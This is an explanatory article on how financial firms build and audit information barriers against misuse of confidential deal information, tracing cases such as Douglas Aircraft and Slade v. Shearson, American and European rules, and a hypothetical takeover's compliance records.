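# Information barriers (Chinese walls) in financial firms, how they are audited, and what they teach about AI systems

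## What an information barrier is and where it came from

An information barrier is the set of policies, physical and technical separations, and records that a financial firm uses to keep confidential information in one part of its business from reaching another. Older names for it are "Chinese wall" and "ethical wall". Large banks and brokerages need barriers because they advise companies on mergers and raise money for them, which gives them confidential information. They also trade shares, publish opinions on shares and manage other people's savings, and that information would be very valuable in this work. American, European and British rules let one firm do both kinds of work if a barrier separates them. People in finance have long asked whether barriers work and how anyone could tell from the records. The same questions now apply to software, because firms let AI systems read confidential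 deal files.

Suppose a company called Alder hires a bank to advise it on buying a rival, Birch, whose shares trade at $40. Alder plans to offer $55, and a few dozen bankers know this. Elsewhere in the bank, a trader is deciding whether to buy Birch shares with the bank's money, and a broker has a customer who wants to sell 500. If the trader buys because of what the bankers know, the bank profits at the expense of whoever sold at $40. If the broker warns the customer, the broker gives away Alder's secret and commits the offence called tipping. If the broker keeps quiet and takes the order, the customer loses $7,500 that the bank could have saved them.

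*The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall* (Varn, 1984) divides this problem into duties the bank owes to different people. The bank must keep Alder's secret. It owes the investing public a duty not to trade on the secret or pass it on. It also owes its brokerage customers fair dealing, which, read literally, means telling them every material fact it knows about a share they are about to trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, derived that last duty from the "shingle theory", which holds that a broker who hangs out a shingle, or business sign, implicitly promises to treat the public fairly. The law ordinarily presumes that a firm knows whatever its employees know, so no firm could obey all these duties to the letter. A barrier is meant to keep the broker from learning the secret, so that the firm can try to persuade a court that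 the broker's ignorance is enough.

Alder's plan is *material nonpublic information* (MNPI): information not known to the public that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade. A federal appeals court clarified much of this definition in 1968, in a case about insiders at the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur who had bought its shares before it announced its drilling results. The SEC's *34th Annual Report* (1969) explained that, under the ruling, whether an uncertain event is material depends on the balance between its probability and its likely importance to the company. A big enough merger can therefore be material while still under negotiation, even if it is fairly unlikely to happen. Information also stays nonpublic until the market has received it, so the Texas Gulf insiders who traded before the news ran on the Dow Jones ticker broke the law, even if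 reporters already had it.

The departments that routinely receive clients' secrets form the *private side* of a firm. The *public side* trades, sells and publishes research. Some public-side traders do *proprietary trading*, which means trading with the firm's own money for its own profit, so a leak to them would benefit the firm most directly. A compliance team called the *control room* sits between the two sides. Bankers tell it about their deals, and it puts the securities involved on a secret watch list and a widely circulated restricted list. It then checks trading against both lists. Senior managers and control functions such as risk management are *above the wall*, meaning they may see information from both sides.

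### The Douglas Aircraft case

Merrill Lynch, generally considered the largest securities firm in the United States, had no formal information barrier in 1966. That spring Douglas Aircraft, a maker of airliners, chose it as managing underwriter for a planned $75 million sale of convertible debentures, which are bonds that the holder can exchange for shares. An underwriter organises the sale of new securities and must first examine the issuer's finances closely, so Merrill's bankers saw Douglas's internal forecasts.

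Blair (1970), in *In the Matter of Investors Management Co., Inc*, reconstructed what followed, at times hour by hour, from the testimony of those involved. Warren Blair was the SEC hearing examiner who tried the case against the funds that had received the tips. In early spring Douglas expected to earn $4 to $4.50 a share for the year. By late April it expected about $3.50, and around June 1 it expected $2 to $3. Each time, Dean Woodman, who ran Merrill's West Coast underwriting office, passed the new number to Archangelo Catapano, the firm's senior aerospace analyst in New York. This broke no rule, since Merrill's policy was to get the research specialist's view before going ahead with an underwriting, and Woodman regarded Catapano as a partner in the deal. Catapano promised to discuss the figures only with two named executives, but then told an assistant and the head of the institutional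 services department.

On Monday, June 20, after a weekend of checking, Douglas's finance staff reported that the company had earned only 49 cents a share in six months. It had earned 85 cents in the first five, so it had lost money in May. The staff expected the full year to end between a profit of 40 cents a share and a loss of 20 cents. The company's president telephoned Woodman early that morning. Blair found that Woodman told Catapano the same day. Woodman could not remember doing so, so Blair inferred it from the two men's habits and from what Catapano did next.

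By half past two on Tuesday, Catapano had given the news to two institutional salesmen, who started calling their clients, which were investment funds. One of the funds, Madison, placed its order shortly after the call and sold 6,000 shares before the market closed. Two more salesmen heard the news from the first two and called their own clients. The office manager then ordered everyone to stop until he could check the information, but the next morning one of the salesmen called Investors Management, an adviser to mutual funds. Its clients sold 113,300 Douglas shares over two days for almost $9.8 million.

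Other investors did not know about the tip, and Douglas shares closed more than a point higher on both Tuesday and Wednesday. On Friday morning the company announced that it had earned 12 cents a share for the half-year and expected little or no profit for the whole year, which was worse than the tip. In its 1968 report on the charges, Time magazine said the share price fell from 90½ to 64⅜ within a week and the forewarned sellers saved an estimated $4.5 million. The SEC found that Merrill's favoured clients had sold a total of more than 190,000 shares before the announcement. Some of these were short sales, in which the seller borrows shares to sell and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. Over the same days Merrill was buying Douglas shares for other customers who did not know about the tip.

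Merrill at first denied any wrongdoing. In November 1968 it settled, accepting the SEC's findings without admitting the charges. The SEC suspended the firm's New York institutional sales office for 21 days and its West Coast underwriting office for 15. It also censured ten people and suspended seven, one of them for 60 days.

The lasting part of the settlement was a short Statement of Policy, which Varn reprints. It forbade members of the underwriting division to disclose material information from a corporate client to anyone outside the division except senior executives, the legal department, the lawyers and accountants on the deal, other firms considering joining the underwriting, and research staff whose views the underwriters wanted. These recipients had to keep the information on the same terms. The exception for research still allowed information to pass by the route the Douglas figures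 had taken. But the policy replaced a private promise between two colleagues with a rule of the firm, which the firm had committed to the SEC to enforce.

The SEC wrote that it could not determine in advance whether the policy Statement would prove adequate in all circumstances. It also pointed out that prompt publication of the news would also have prevented the harm, and Merrill promised to use its best efforts to get clients to publish.

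### Earlier barriers, and why tips were worth giving away

The legal scholar Dolgopolov, in *Insider Trading, Chinese Walls, and Brokerage Commissions*, calls the Merrill policy the first formal Chinese wall in the securities industry. Informal ones existed earlier, mostly to deal with brokers who sat on company boards. In *Cady, Roberts* (1961), the SEC ruled that a brokerage broke the law when it sold shares after a colleague on the company's board passed on news of a dividend cut. The New York Stock Exchange responded in 1962 with a circular telling brokers who were also directors to keep the board's secrets from their own partners, customers, and research and trading departments. A 1963 SEC study found that some firms avoided internal discussion of companies on whose boards they sat, or made no recommendations about them. Dolgopolov thinks such practices were probably uncommon and rarely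 enforced. Merrill had kept its people off corporate boards since 1945 for fear of conflicts, and it received the Douglas figures through underwriting instead.

Merrill's clients gave it commissions rather than openly paying for the tip. They either traded through Merrill or told the broker who handled the trade to pass Merrill part of the commission, an arrangement known as a give-up. Dolgopolov bases an explanation of the whole episode on this detail.

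Members of the New York Stock Exchange had charged fixed minimum commissions since the 1792 agreement to which the exchange traces its origin. In the 1960s the rate was uniform per hundred shares, so an order for 1,000 shares cost the customer ten times as much as an order for 100, though the broker's work was about the same. Mutual funds and other institutions were by then trading in large blocks. Brokers earned far more on these orders than they spent handling them, and would have cut their prices to win more, but the exchange's rules forbade it. Instead they offered free research, private telephone lines and give-ups. By the middle of the decade brokers would give up as much as 60 percent of a commission, and in 1968 exchange members gave up 38 percent of the $243 million that investment companies paid them. A tip was an even better rebate, because it cost the broker almost nothing and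 the exchange could not easily detect it.

Dolgopolov's evidence comes largely from SEC cases of the period. In one, the SEC alleged that a broker on the board of Ramer Industries had given inside information to the fund manager Frederic Mates, who placed orders with the broker for 27,000 Ramer shares on behalf of three funds. None of the funds had done business with that broker before. In another, the fund adviser Investors Diversified Services settled in 1972 by adopting a policy against allocating commissions in return for inside information, which suggests that the practice existed. By that November, a memorandum in The Lipton Archive's *Recent Developments* (1972) recommended the settlement as a guide to handling inside information. In 1973 the SEC's chairman, G. Bradford Cook, complained of firms that routinely passed on inside information as "research" in exchange for commissions.

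Dolgopolov's argument makes a good case that fixed commissions gave brokers a strong motive to tip large clients. It is weaker as a complete account of where barriers came from, for reasons that partly appear in the article itself. Brokers would want to please large clients with tips under any system of prices, and a few of the SEC's early cases concerned markets without fixed commissions. *Cady, Roberts* shows little sign that the SEC or the exchange was worried about tips as rebates. Barriers also kept spreading after fixed commissions ended on May 1, 1975. The thesis explains rather well why the trouble broke out on Wall Street in the 1960s, but the conflicting duties that Varn described seem enough to explain why barriers have lasted.

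### From a settlement to the rule book

For twelve years after the Merrill settlement, no SEC rule gave firms a defence for having a barrier, and the courts left the value of barriers unsettled in *Slade v. Shearson, Hammill*, a customers' suit of the 1970s. The first rule to provide that defence grew out of concern about takeovers. Vincent Chiarella, an employee of a financial printer, had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents his employer handled and bought their shares. In March 1980 the Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that merely possessing such information creates no duty to disclose it. The SEC had already proposed a stricter rule for tender offers, which are public offers to buy a company's shares directly from its shareholders, and it adopted it as Rule 14e-3 that September.

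The rule applies to anyone who holds material information about a tender offer and knows, or has reason to know, that the information is nonpublic and came from the bidder or the target, directly or through others. That person must either publish the information or not trade the shares. The law also treats a bank as a person. The SEC's *Tender Offers* (1980), the release that adopted the rule, discusses a firm in which one department learns of an offer while a separate department, unaware of it, buys the target's shares. The firm appears to have broken the rule even though nobody misused the information.

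Paragraph (b) is the safe harbour for that case. To use it, the firm must prove that the individuals who made the investment decision did not know the information, and that it had policies, reasonable for its kind of business, to ensure that those individuals would not violate the rule. Such policies may restrict trading in the shares or stop the individuals from learning the information. If the firm's trader did know, the firm loses the safe harbour, however good its policies were.

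An earlier draft would have required the firm to prove that the decision makers had no *access* to the information. Commenters objected that this would be hard to prove, especially for small firms, so the SEC required proof only that they did not *know* it. The change made the defence easier to claim but harder to check, because access leaves traces, such as permissions and opened files, that knowledge does not. Deloitte's *Regulation 14E* shows no amendment to Rule 14e-3 since 1980, so the wording still stands. Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted in 2000, gives firms a similar defence in insider trading cases generally. It too accepts policies that keep decision makers unaware of the information, as FindLaw's *Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* shows.

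Congress made barriers compulsory in the Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988. Under what is now Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, every registered broker or dealer must "establish, maintain, and enforce written policies and procedures reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of MNPI, taking into account the nature of its business. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act puts the same duty on investment advisers. The 1988 Act also added a penalty of up to $1 million or three times the profit, whichever is greater, for firms whose employees trade on inside information or pass it on. A brokerage is liable if it knowingly or recklessly ignored the danger, or if its failure to maintain or enforce its procedures contributed substantially to the offence.

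The Act requires a firm to have a reasonable barrier but does not specify how to build one. It gave the SEC power to prescribe what the procedures should contain. In *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures Designed to Segment the Flow* (1990), the SEC's staff named some minimum elements, including written records and reviews of employee and proprietary trading, but advised against a detailed rule. They preferred to leave improvement to inspections by the exchanges and the brokers' own regulatory body.

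The European defence is in one respect stricter than the one in Rule 14e-3. Under Article 9 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, a firm that held inside information when it traded is not deemed to have used it if two conditions are met. The firm must have had adequate and effective arrangements ensuring that neither the person who made the decision nor anyone else who may have influenced it possessed the information, and the firm must not have encouraged or induced the trade. Rule 14e-3 covers only those who make the decision, and the SEC's release expressly left out people with a purely supervisory role. A senior manager above the wall who drops a hint to a trader would therefore more clearly be a problem under the European wording.

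The British rule on Chinese walls is in section 10.2 of SYSC, a part of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook. A firm that maintains a wall may withhold information held on one side from the clients it serves on the other, and may let its staff do the same. Where a conduct rule depends on what the firm knew, the firm does not count as knowing something that the wall kept from the individuals involved. In the example of Alder and Birch, the broker may therefore take the customer's phone order if he doesn't know the information held on the other side of the wall.

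In 2003 American regulators extended information barriers beyond protecting secrets, to limit bankers' influence over research analysts. Ten large investment banks paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their analysts had praised companies to win banking business from them. The settlement barred bankers from influencing analysts' pay and kept analysts out of sales pitches. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, now applies similar limits to American brokers generally through its Rule 2241. Dolgopolov sees a possible link between these conflicts of interest and the period after 1975, when competition drove commissions down, research no longer paid for itself, and investment banking began to fund it.

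### The name

The term "Chinese wall" refers to the Great Wall of China, which Varn thought was "not a particularly apt" metaphor for a set of rules and office arrangements. One prominent investment bank called its policy the "Iron Curtain" instead, and "Bamboo Curtain" was a substitute term in Britain.

The best-known objection to the phrase "Chinese wall" came from Harry Low, a California appeals judge, in a 1988 case about the accountants Peat Marwick. He wrote that the phrase had an ethnic focus which many people would consider a subtle form of linguistic discrimination, and urged lawyers to abandon it. He also thought it inaccurate, because the Great Wall kept outsiders out, while a barrier inside a firm has to stop communication in both directions. Many firms have since dropped the phrase for similar reasons. American regulators now usually write "information barrier", though the British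 handbook still uses "Chinese walls".

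## How a barrier works during a deal, and the records it produces

A barrier matters most in the weeks when a deal exists but the public does not yet know about it. This section follows a barrier through those weeks, using Alder's bid for Birch with a few details added. The bank is American. Birch's shares trade in New York. Alder's trade in Amsterdam, and Alder will pay for part of the purchase by selling new shares, so European rules on inside information also apply. The deal runs from September 8 to November 16, 2026.

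Only the companies, people and dates are imaginary; the bank's procedures follow what American examiners saw at real firms. SEC staff visited 23 brokers for the 1990 report on barriers. Examiners from the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA looked at 19 for the SEC's *Staff Summary Report on Examinations of Information Barriers* (2012).

### The first call

On Tuesday, September 8, Alder's finance director calls a senior banker and asks for a proposal to buy Birch. By evening four people at the bank know: the banker, two colleagues who will do the calculations, and the head of investment banking. The banker should tell the control room that day, even though Alder has signed nothing and may drop the idea. *Protecting Firm and Client Information*, an outline by Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards for an industry panel, lists events that often call for a barrier, and two have already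 happened. Alder has asked for a specific proposal, and the bank knows the target's name.

The control room depends on that report. Barrack and colleagues describe bankers and traders as the first line of defence, because they are the ones who notice that they have learned something secret. *Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012), a summary of the 2012 report, describes ways to depend on them less. Some firms have software that notifies the control room automatically. Other control rooms read the bankers' pipeline reports, which list deals in prospect, and the minutes of the commitment committee, the senior group that decides whether the firm will put its own money behind a deal. The control room can receive these documents well after the firm has learned the secret.

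The control room then decides whether the news is material. Alder's plan would probably pass the Texas Gulf Sulphur test even at this early stage. The control room writes down its reasons, and it should do so even when it decides that information is *not* material, because nobody can later judge a decision that left no record. The law firm Proskauer describes this difficulty in its summary of the 2012 report. The SEC staff also urged firms not to assume that whole categories, such as all investment-grade offerings, are immaterial.

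Alder signs the engagement letter, the contract that formally hires the bank, on Thursday, October 8. Some firms have used that signature as the trigger for a watch-list entry because it gives a clear date. In this deal, that would leave Birch off the list for 30 days, during which the bank's traders could buy Birch shares and nobody would compare their orders with what the bankers knew. In 1990 the SEC staff raised concerns about automatic triggers like this, because a firm often learns the secret well before the letter is signed. They preferred that firms decide case by case, with compliance reviewing the decisions. In 2012 examiners still found firms that waited for a formal mandate.

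A firm that adds a share to its list late can review earlier trading. In 1990 firms typically went back between five and 30 business days. In this case, a 30-day review would reach back past September 8, but a five-day review would reach back only to October 1.

### The watch list

The control room enters Birch and Alder on the watch list and logs the time. Only a few people may read the list. In 1990 these were usually the compliance or legal department, the head of investment banking, some senior managers and sometimes the head of research or of proprietary trading. The head of investment banking generally proposed an entry, and compliance advised on it or approved it. At a few firms the bankers decided alone, so compliance could not tell if the head of investment banking habitually waited too long to add companies.

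At most firms, the entry changes nothing that brokers or customers can see, and they can keep trading Birch. Compliance reviews recent trading, then checks each day's trades the next day, focusing mainly on those by staff and for the firm's own account. It questions an employee about a purchase only if a pattern develops or the employee has an obvious link to someone who knows the secret.

One large New York firm split its watch list into three so that its response depended on how far a deal had gone. Suppose Alder had told that firm in August that it wanted to buy a company but had not picked one. The firm would have put Alder on its plain "grey" list, without restricting trading or starting trade surveillance. The director of research compliance would only have reviewed research reports on Alder. Once a project could move the share price, the client went on the "grey-arb" list, and the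 firm restricted trading by its merger arbitrage desk, which bets on takeovers. If the project could move the share price and also involved merger activity, the share went on the "grey-M&A" list, and the firm restricted proprietary trading and reviewed staff trades. Birch would have gone straight onto that list on September 8. The scheme spares desks some unnecessary restrictions, but the control room has to make more judgements about every deal.

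Several firms admitted to the SEC staff in 1990 that shares often stayed on their watch lists long after the need had passed, because people concentrated on adding shares and neglected to remove them. Some held regular meetings between bankers and compliance to remove outdated entries, so that reviewers could spend their time on live deals.

### The people who may know

The bank gives the deal a code name, Project Lantern, and the team uses it in every message and file name. The code name hides the deal from anyone who receives a misdirected e-mail or overhears a remark, unless they can guess it from context.

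The team grows to about 40 by the end of September. The rule for adding someone is "need to know", a standard that Barrack and colleagues admit is "somewhat amorphous". It clearly covers the bankers, their supervisors and the lawyers. It also includes people who do no deal work, such as credit officers, computer staff and the employees who print the documents. The bank adds each person to a deal-team list with the date.

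All 23 firms in the 1990 review kept their departments physically apart and limited entry to offices, files and computers. A minority also had their telephone lines checked for security. By 2012 firms were adding controls inside their computer systems. Proskauer's summary describes deal files that open only for approved team members, bans on logging in from outside the office, and computers that cannot copy to a removable drive. Some firms made bankers mark each e-mail as fit to leave the department. Some also switched off automatic address completion, so that a banker could not send Birch's forecasts to the wrong person by accepting a suggested address.

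These controls also produce records. When it announced the 2012 report, the SEC noted that brokers often monitored key-card and network permissions, and often tracked which employees had opened electronic sources of confidential information. Such logs are more complete than records that rely on a banker's memory, because the computer makes an entry every time. But they only cover access, so the bank has no record if two colleagues discuss Project Lantern in a lift.

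On Monday, October 12, Birch agrees to open its books and sets up a virtual data room, a website that holds its contracts and accounts. Each member of Alder's team gets a personal log-on, and the site records who opened which document and when. Whoever runs the room should cancel a person's log-on when they leave the deal and keep the audit trail after the deal closes. In 2012, examiners found that firms did not reliably do either.

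### Bringing an analyst over the wall

On September 21 the bankers want to know whether Birch's main product will still sell in five years. The research analyst who covers Birch knows more about this than anyone else at the firm, but works on the public side of the barrier.

Bankers usually start by asking the analyst a question without saying why. The SEC staff found in 1990 that this often failed because the question itself tipped off the analyst. An analyst who has heard rumours about Birch can work out why an investment banker is suddenly interested in its product.

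The alternative is a wall-crossing, which Barrack and colleagues recommend that compliance approve in advance and supervisors carry out. In this case the bankers apply to the control room, which consults the head of research and agrees. The analyst's supervisor explains what accepting will involve before a banker reveals the plan. The control room logs the analyst's name, the project, the reason, the approver and the time. From then on compliance treats the analyst as a temporary member of the investment banking department and reviews the analyst's trading as strictly as a banker's. The analyst stops publishing on Birch and gives clients neutral answers. In 1990 some investment banking departments approved crossings themselves and told compliance later. At other firms compliance kept no record of crossings or never heard about them, so it could not know whose trading needed closer review.

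The crossing ends when the information becomes public or goes stale. Pinedo notes that some firms wait a fixed period before lifting the restrictions. This helps when a deal is abandoned without an announcement, because no public event marks when the information stopped mattering. An analyst who has seen Birch's unpublished forecasts still holds MNPI on the day the bid is announced, so the control room needs to know what the analyst saw and when before it signs the release.

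A few firms avoided crossings by including the head of research, or a liaison officer, in the small group that knew about every deal. That person could often get the bankers an answer without alerting the analyst. Most firms preferred to keep the group smaller.

### When a precaution gives the secret away

A bank that suddenly treats Birch shares differently from other shares reveals to observers that it knows something about Birch. The SEC staff found this problem at almost every desk they examined in 1990, and the firms had dealt with it in different ways.

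The bank is a market maker in Birch, which means it stands ready all day to buy or sell the shares at prices it quotes. If it withdrew on September 8, other dealers would notice within hours. Withdrawal is the strongest signal at regional firms, which often sell a small company's first shares to the public on the understanding that they will keep making a market in them. Firms therefore generally let market makers continue. Some told them to stay passive, which means only taking the other side of orders that customers bring unasked. Others thought the instruction unnecessary because their market makers always worked that way. If the market maker continues, the bank may buy Birch shares from a customer while its own bankers are planning a higher offer. It will then have to show that the market maker did not know about the planned offer and was not building up a position.

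Block traders handle orders too large for the ordinary market, and often buy part of the customer's shares with the firm's money to get the rest sold at a good price. Nine of the 23 firms did this, and most of them let it continue during a secret deal. They argued that the customer starts each trade, so the firm isn't pursuing an investment aim of its own. They also argued that if an active desk suddenly stopped trading, investors would suspect that the firm had information, probably good news. A few firms restricted the desk, so their customers had to sell large holdings slowly, possibly at a range of prices.

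The arguments for carrying on are much weaker for a merger arbitrage desk. It chooses its own trades, and a takeover bid is exactly what it hopes to profit from. Practice in 1990 varied accordingly:

- Some firms told the desk nothing and let it trade. This gives away no secret, but the firm may make a large profit that it must later explain.
- Others told the desk that the firm had confidential information, or had a client in the deal, and made it stop. Some allowed it one chance to sell what it already held, because a share can stay on the watch list for a year or more. The firm then has no suspicious profits to explain, but more people know that something is happening.
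- Three firms let the desk take positions only after a public announcement. They gave up the profits of guessing right early and in return rarely faced the problem, although people can disagree about what counts as an announcement.

The SEC staff thought a freeze was prudent, and held that a firm that let the desk keep trading should face a much heavier burden of proving its procedures adequate. The one-time sale deserves more suspicion than the staff gave it. When the desk sells Birch before the bid, the bank misses a profit and nobody will complain. But if the secret were bad news, like the losses at Douglas Aircraft, the same permission would let the bank sell its shares to buyers who did not know about it.

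Suppose a junior analyst who has not been brought over the wall has written a report recommending the sale of Birch, due out on October 5. The bankers know the advice is wrong. Most firms in 1990 would have delayed the report or withdrawn it. Large firms found this easier because they could plausibly tell the author that the compliance reviewer was busy with more urgent work. When that excuse was no longer plausible, they usually brought the author over the wall too. Two firms refused to interfere and would have published. Publishing keeps the barrier intact, but customers who follow the advice miss the gain from the bid. Even those two firms would have held back a report if its author had independently discovered the secret, since publication would look like a leak.

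A small staff trade, such as a clerk buying 100 Birch shares on October 13, raises the same difficulty. A few regional firms cancelled such trades without giving a reason, which the SEC staff thought was probably a clear tip to the employee. Most firms let such trades stand and reviewed them.

A precaution reveals nothing if it applies to every share all the time. Many firms already had rules of this kind in 1990, such as requiring staff to hold any share for a minimum period, which ranged from 30 days to a year. Proskauer gives a later example of some firms that reverse every staff trade made without prior permission, even one they would have approved. A clerk whose Birch purchase is reversed under that rule learns only that the bank enforces its rules. But such rules inconvenience staff every day, including the great majority of days when the bank has no secret about the share in question.

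### Sounding out investors

On Monday, November 9, the bank phones five fund managers to ask whether they would buy new Alder shares to help pay for Birch. European law calls this a *market sounding*, which means telling possible investors about a transaction before its announcement in order to gauge their interest. It amounts to a wall-crossing for people outside the bank.

The European Union revised the rules with its Listing Act, which took effect on December 4, 2024. Moalem and Steenberg (2025), in *The EU Listing Act*, explain that the definition of a market sounding now also covers soundings for deals that the company never announces. Two duties are compulsory. Before each disclosure, the bank must consider whether it will be giving out inside information and write down its conclusion and reasons. It must also tell the fund managers as soon as it judges that what they heard is no longer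 inside information, which matters most if the deal collapses.

Six further conditions are optional. They require the bank to

- obtain the fund manager's consent before revealing anything;
- warn against trading on the information;
- warn against cancelling or changing existing orders because of it;
- explain the duty to keep it secret;
- record what it disclosed, to whom and when; and
- give that record to the regulator on request.

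A bank that meets these conditions as well as the compulsory duties has a safe harbour against a charge of unlawful disclosure. If it ignores the conditions, it must defend the disclosure in some other way, though nobody may presume that it broke the law. Most banks will probably go on using the safe harbour, since it takes little more than a script and a form.

American firms reach a similar result through agreements. According to Pinedo, they may ask each investor in advance, often through its legal or compliance department, how it wants to receive confidential information. They then get the investor to promise confidentiality in writing, by e-mail or orally. Most of the firms examined in 2012 kept a log of their contacts with investors. Some relied on oral promises alone, which makes later misuse harder to monitor.

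### Insider lists

European law also requires Alder to keep an *insider list* of everyone who works for it or performs tasks for it and has access to its inside information. The bank must keep its own list because it acts on Alder's behalf. The fund managers don't work for Alder or perform tasks for it, so their names go in the sounding record instead.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1291* (2026) has prescribed the format since July 5, 2026. Each piece of inside information gets a separate section, so Alder needs one for the purchase of Birch and another if the share sale is a distinct secret. A section starts with a description of the information and the date and time at which Alder identified it. For each person it then gives

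- name and work telephone number;
- function and reason for being on the list;
- the date and time at which access began and ended, in UTC; and
- national identification number, or date of birth if there is none.

Alder must keep the list electronically, restrict access to it, and preserve earlier versions. An investigator can therefore see whether somebody added a name later.

The new templates require less information than the old ones. Eubelius' *EU Listing Act update* notes that companies no longer record home addresses, personal telephone numbers or surnames at birth. Alder now needs to name only one contact person at the bank, so the analyst who crossed the wall on September 21 will appear on the bank's list but not on Alder's. A regulator who wants the whole chain must collect both lists. Britain has made no corresponding change, as Arthur Cox's *EU MAR reforms* (2026) points out,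 so a company with shares listed in both London and Amsterdam must now use two formats.

A firm may list people who always have access to all inside information, such as a chief executive, in a separate section for permanent insiders, so that it doesn't have to repeat their names for every deal. For the chief executive, the list then shows only the date general access began, not the time they learned about Birch.

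Alder also has a newer reason to keep the talks secret. A European company must normally publish inside information as soon as possible. HSF Kramer's *Amendments to EU MAR* explains that since June 5, 2026 a company need not announce the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process, only the final event. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2026) makes clear that the exemption holds only while the company keeps those steps confidential. If someone at the bank leaks the talks in October, Alder may have to announce a bid it has not finished negotiating.

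### The announcement

Alder's board approves the offer on the evening of Sunday, November 15, and the company announces it before trading opens on Monday. Shortly before the announcement, the control room puts Birch and Alder on the restricted list. In 1990 most firms published this list on their brokers' screens, with an R beside the name of each share. Neither the bank nor its staff may now trade the shares for their own accounts, and brokers may not solicit orders for them. Firms generally cancelled any trade that broke these rules, because cancelling it could no longer give away a secret.

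The bank should keep watching the shares after the announcement because it is still advising Alder and may learn that Alder plans to raise its offer or that a regulator objects. Proskauer notes that some firms took a company off their monitoring lists on the day of the announcement even though their bankers were still working on the deal.

Banks with no part in the deal also have trades to check. In 1990, at least three large New York firms kept a *rumour list* of companies in newly announced deals, and sometimes of companies that were only the subject of rumours, whether or not they were clients. The firms usually searched the previous 30 business days for suspicious trades by staff, customers or the firm itself. This can catch someone who learned the secret from a friend at another bank. But 30 business days before November 16 is October 5, so the search would miss anyone who bought Birch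 in September, when Alder first called its bankers.

### The records

By the end the bank holds about a dozen kinds of record about Project Lantern, and how long it must keep each one depends on the kind. The SEC staff asked in 1990 for better logs of lists, crossings and trade reviews but named no retention period. The SEC's general record-keeping rule for brokers, Rule 17a-4, requires them to keep business communications for at least three years, including any approval sent by e-mail. In Europe, firms must keep sounding records for at least five years, and insider lists for at least five years after drawing them up or updating them. The 2026 regulation also bars a company from keeping a person's insider-list data for more than five years after that person leaves the list.

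| Record | What it contains | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the control room and materiality note | Companies involved, source of the information, decision and reasons | Control room | Firm's schedule |
| Watch-list log | Dates on which each share joined and left | Control room | Firm's schedule |
| Restricted list | Shares that the firm and its staff may not trade, with dates | Control room, which circulates it | Firm's schedule |
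| Deal-team list | Each person with access, and the date it began | Bankers and control room | Firm's schedule |
| Wall-crossing log | Person, project, reason, approver, times of crossing and release | Control room | Firm's schedule |
| Key-card and file-access logs | Who entered which area or opened which file, and when | Security and computer staff | Firm's schedule |
| Data-room audit trail | Who opened which document, and when | Whoever runs the data room | Firm's schedule; some trails end with the deal |
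| E-mails and other messages | Text, sender, recipients, time | The bank | At least three years (US) |
| Trade reviews | Trades checked, findings and the reason for closing each query | Compliance | Firm's schedule |
| Investor contact log | Investors approached and the form of their confidentiality promise | The bank | Firm's schedule |
| Market-sounding record | Assessment before each disclosure, what the bank disclosed, to whom and when | The bank | At least five years (EU) |
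| Insider list | Each insider, the reason, and the times at which access began and ended | Alder and the bank, separately | At least five years after each update; personal data no more than five years after the person leaves the list (EU) |

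## Legal and economic arguments over whether a barrier can work

If a perfect barrier keeps Alder's plan from the broker, nobody misuses the secret, but the customer who sells Birch shares still loses money that someone at the bank could have saved them. The thesis *Insider dealing and the Chinese wall* separates two issues: whether a wall should clear a firm of insider dealing, and whether a wall that works makes the firm break its duties to its clients. American courts faced the second issue in a suit about a shipping company.

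### Slade v. Shearson, Hammill

Shearson, Hammill was a brokerage whose corporate finance department acted as investment banker to Tidal Marine International while its salesmen sold Tidal's shares to the public. Tidal ran short of cash after its fleet suffered damage that its insurance did not cover. Renee Slade and other customers who had bought the shares sued, alleging that Shearson had known about the trouble and kept selling.

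The two sides in the Second Circuit's *Slade v. Shearson Hammill & Co Inc* (1974) disagreed about most of the facts. Shearson said it heard the bad news in May 1972, several weeks after the last of these purchases, and that its wall kept the news from the salesmen anyway. The plaintiffs said it knew earlier. They also said the wall had let good news through, because corporate finance had sent the salesmen at least four wires praising Tidal's growing fleet, its income and its ability to borrow. Shearson replied that the department checked that the wires contained only public information. Shearson was also the main market maker in Tidal shares. If the plaintiffs were right about the dates, it was selling its own holdings while its customers were buying.

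Shearson's second defence, which Varn reconstructs from its brief, was that even if it had known, the law against using inside information barred it from using the news to stop its salesmen. It argued that a customer steered away from Tidal would have had an unfair advantage over everyone else in the market. The plaintiffs called this "the sheerest exercise in sophistry", because nobody is cheated when a customer does not buy a worthless share.

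In January 1974 Judge Robert Carter, of the federal trial court in New York, refused to dismiss the claim. Under the Texas Gulf Sulphur ruling, anyone with inside information must publish it or abstain from trading in the shares and recommending them. Shearson could not publish Tidal's secret, but it could have told its salesmen to stop recommending the shares. If that put it at a disadvantage against other brokers, it had accepted this by taking on duties to both Tidal and its customers. Two months later Carter acknowledged that his ruling might make it very hard for any firm to be a company's banker and also deal in its shares. He asked the appeals court whether a firm whose bankers hold secret bad news about a client may let its brokers go on soliciting customers to buy the client's shares, using public information that the firm knows to be wrong.

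The SEC and two large securities firms filed briefs on this question. The SEC approved of walls but said a broker who recommends a share implies the firm has a reasonable basis for doing so. It suggested that a firm stop recommending a company's shares as soon as it becomes the company's banker. If the firm did this every time, before it received any confidential information, customers could infer nothing from it.

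Salomon Brothers, which mainly traded large blocks of shares with institutions, also favoured restricted lists. But it wanted the ban to cover only recommendations, so that a firm could still ask customers whether they wanted to buy, without praising the shares. Paine Webber, which relied on its research to sell shares to the public, objected that this would spare Salomon's business and burden its own. It argued that a customer who buys at an inflated price is misled either way. Paine Webber wanted firms to rely on the wall alone, because customers would take a withdrawn recommendation as a sign that the firm had learned something bad. Each firm's reading of the law suited its own business, but Paine Webber's point about withdrawn recommendations is sound, and they are still a problem for control rooms.

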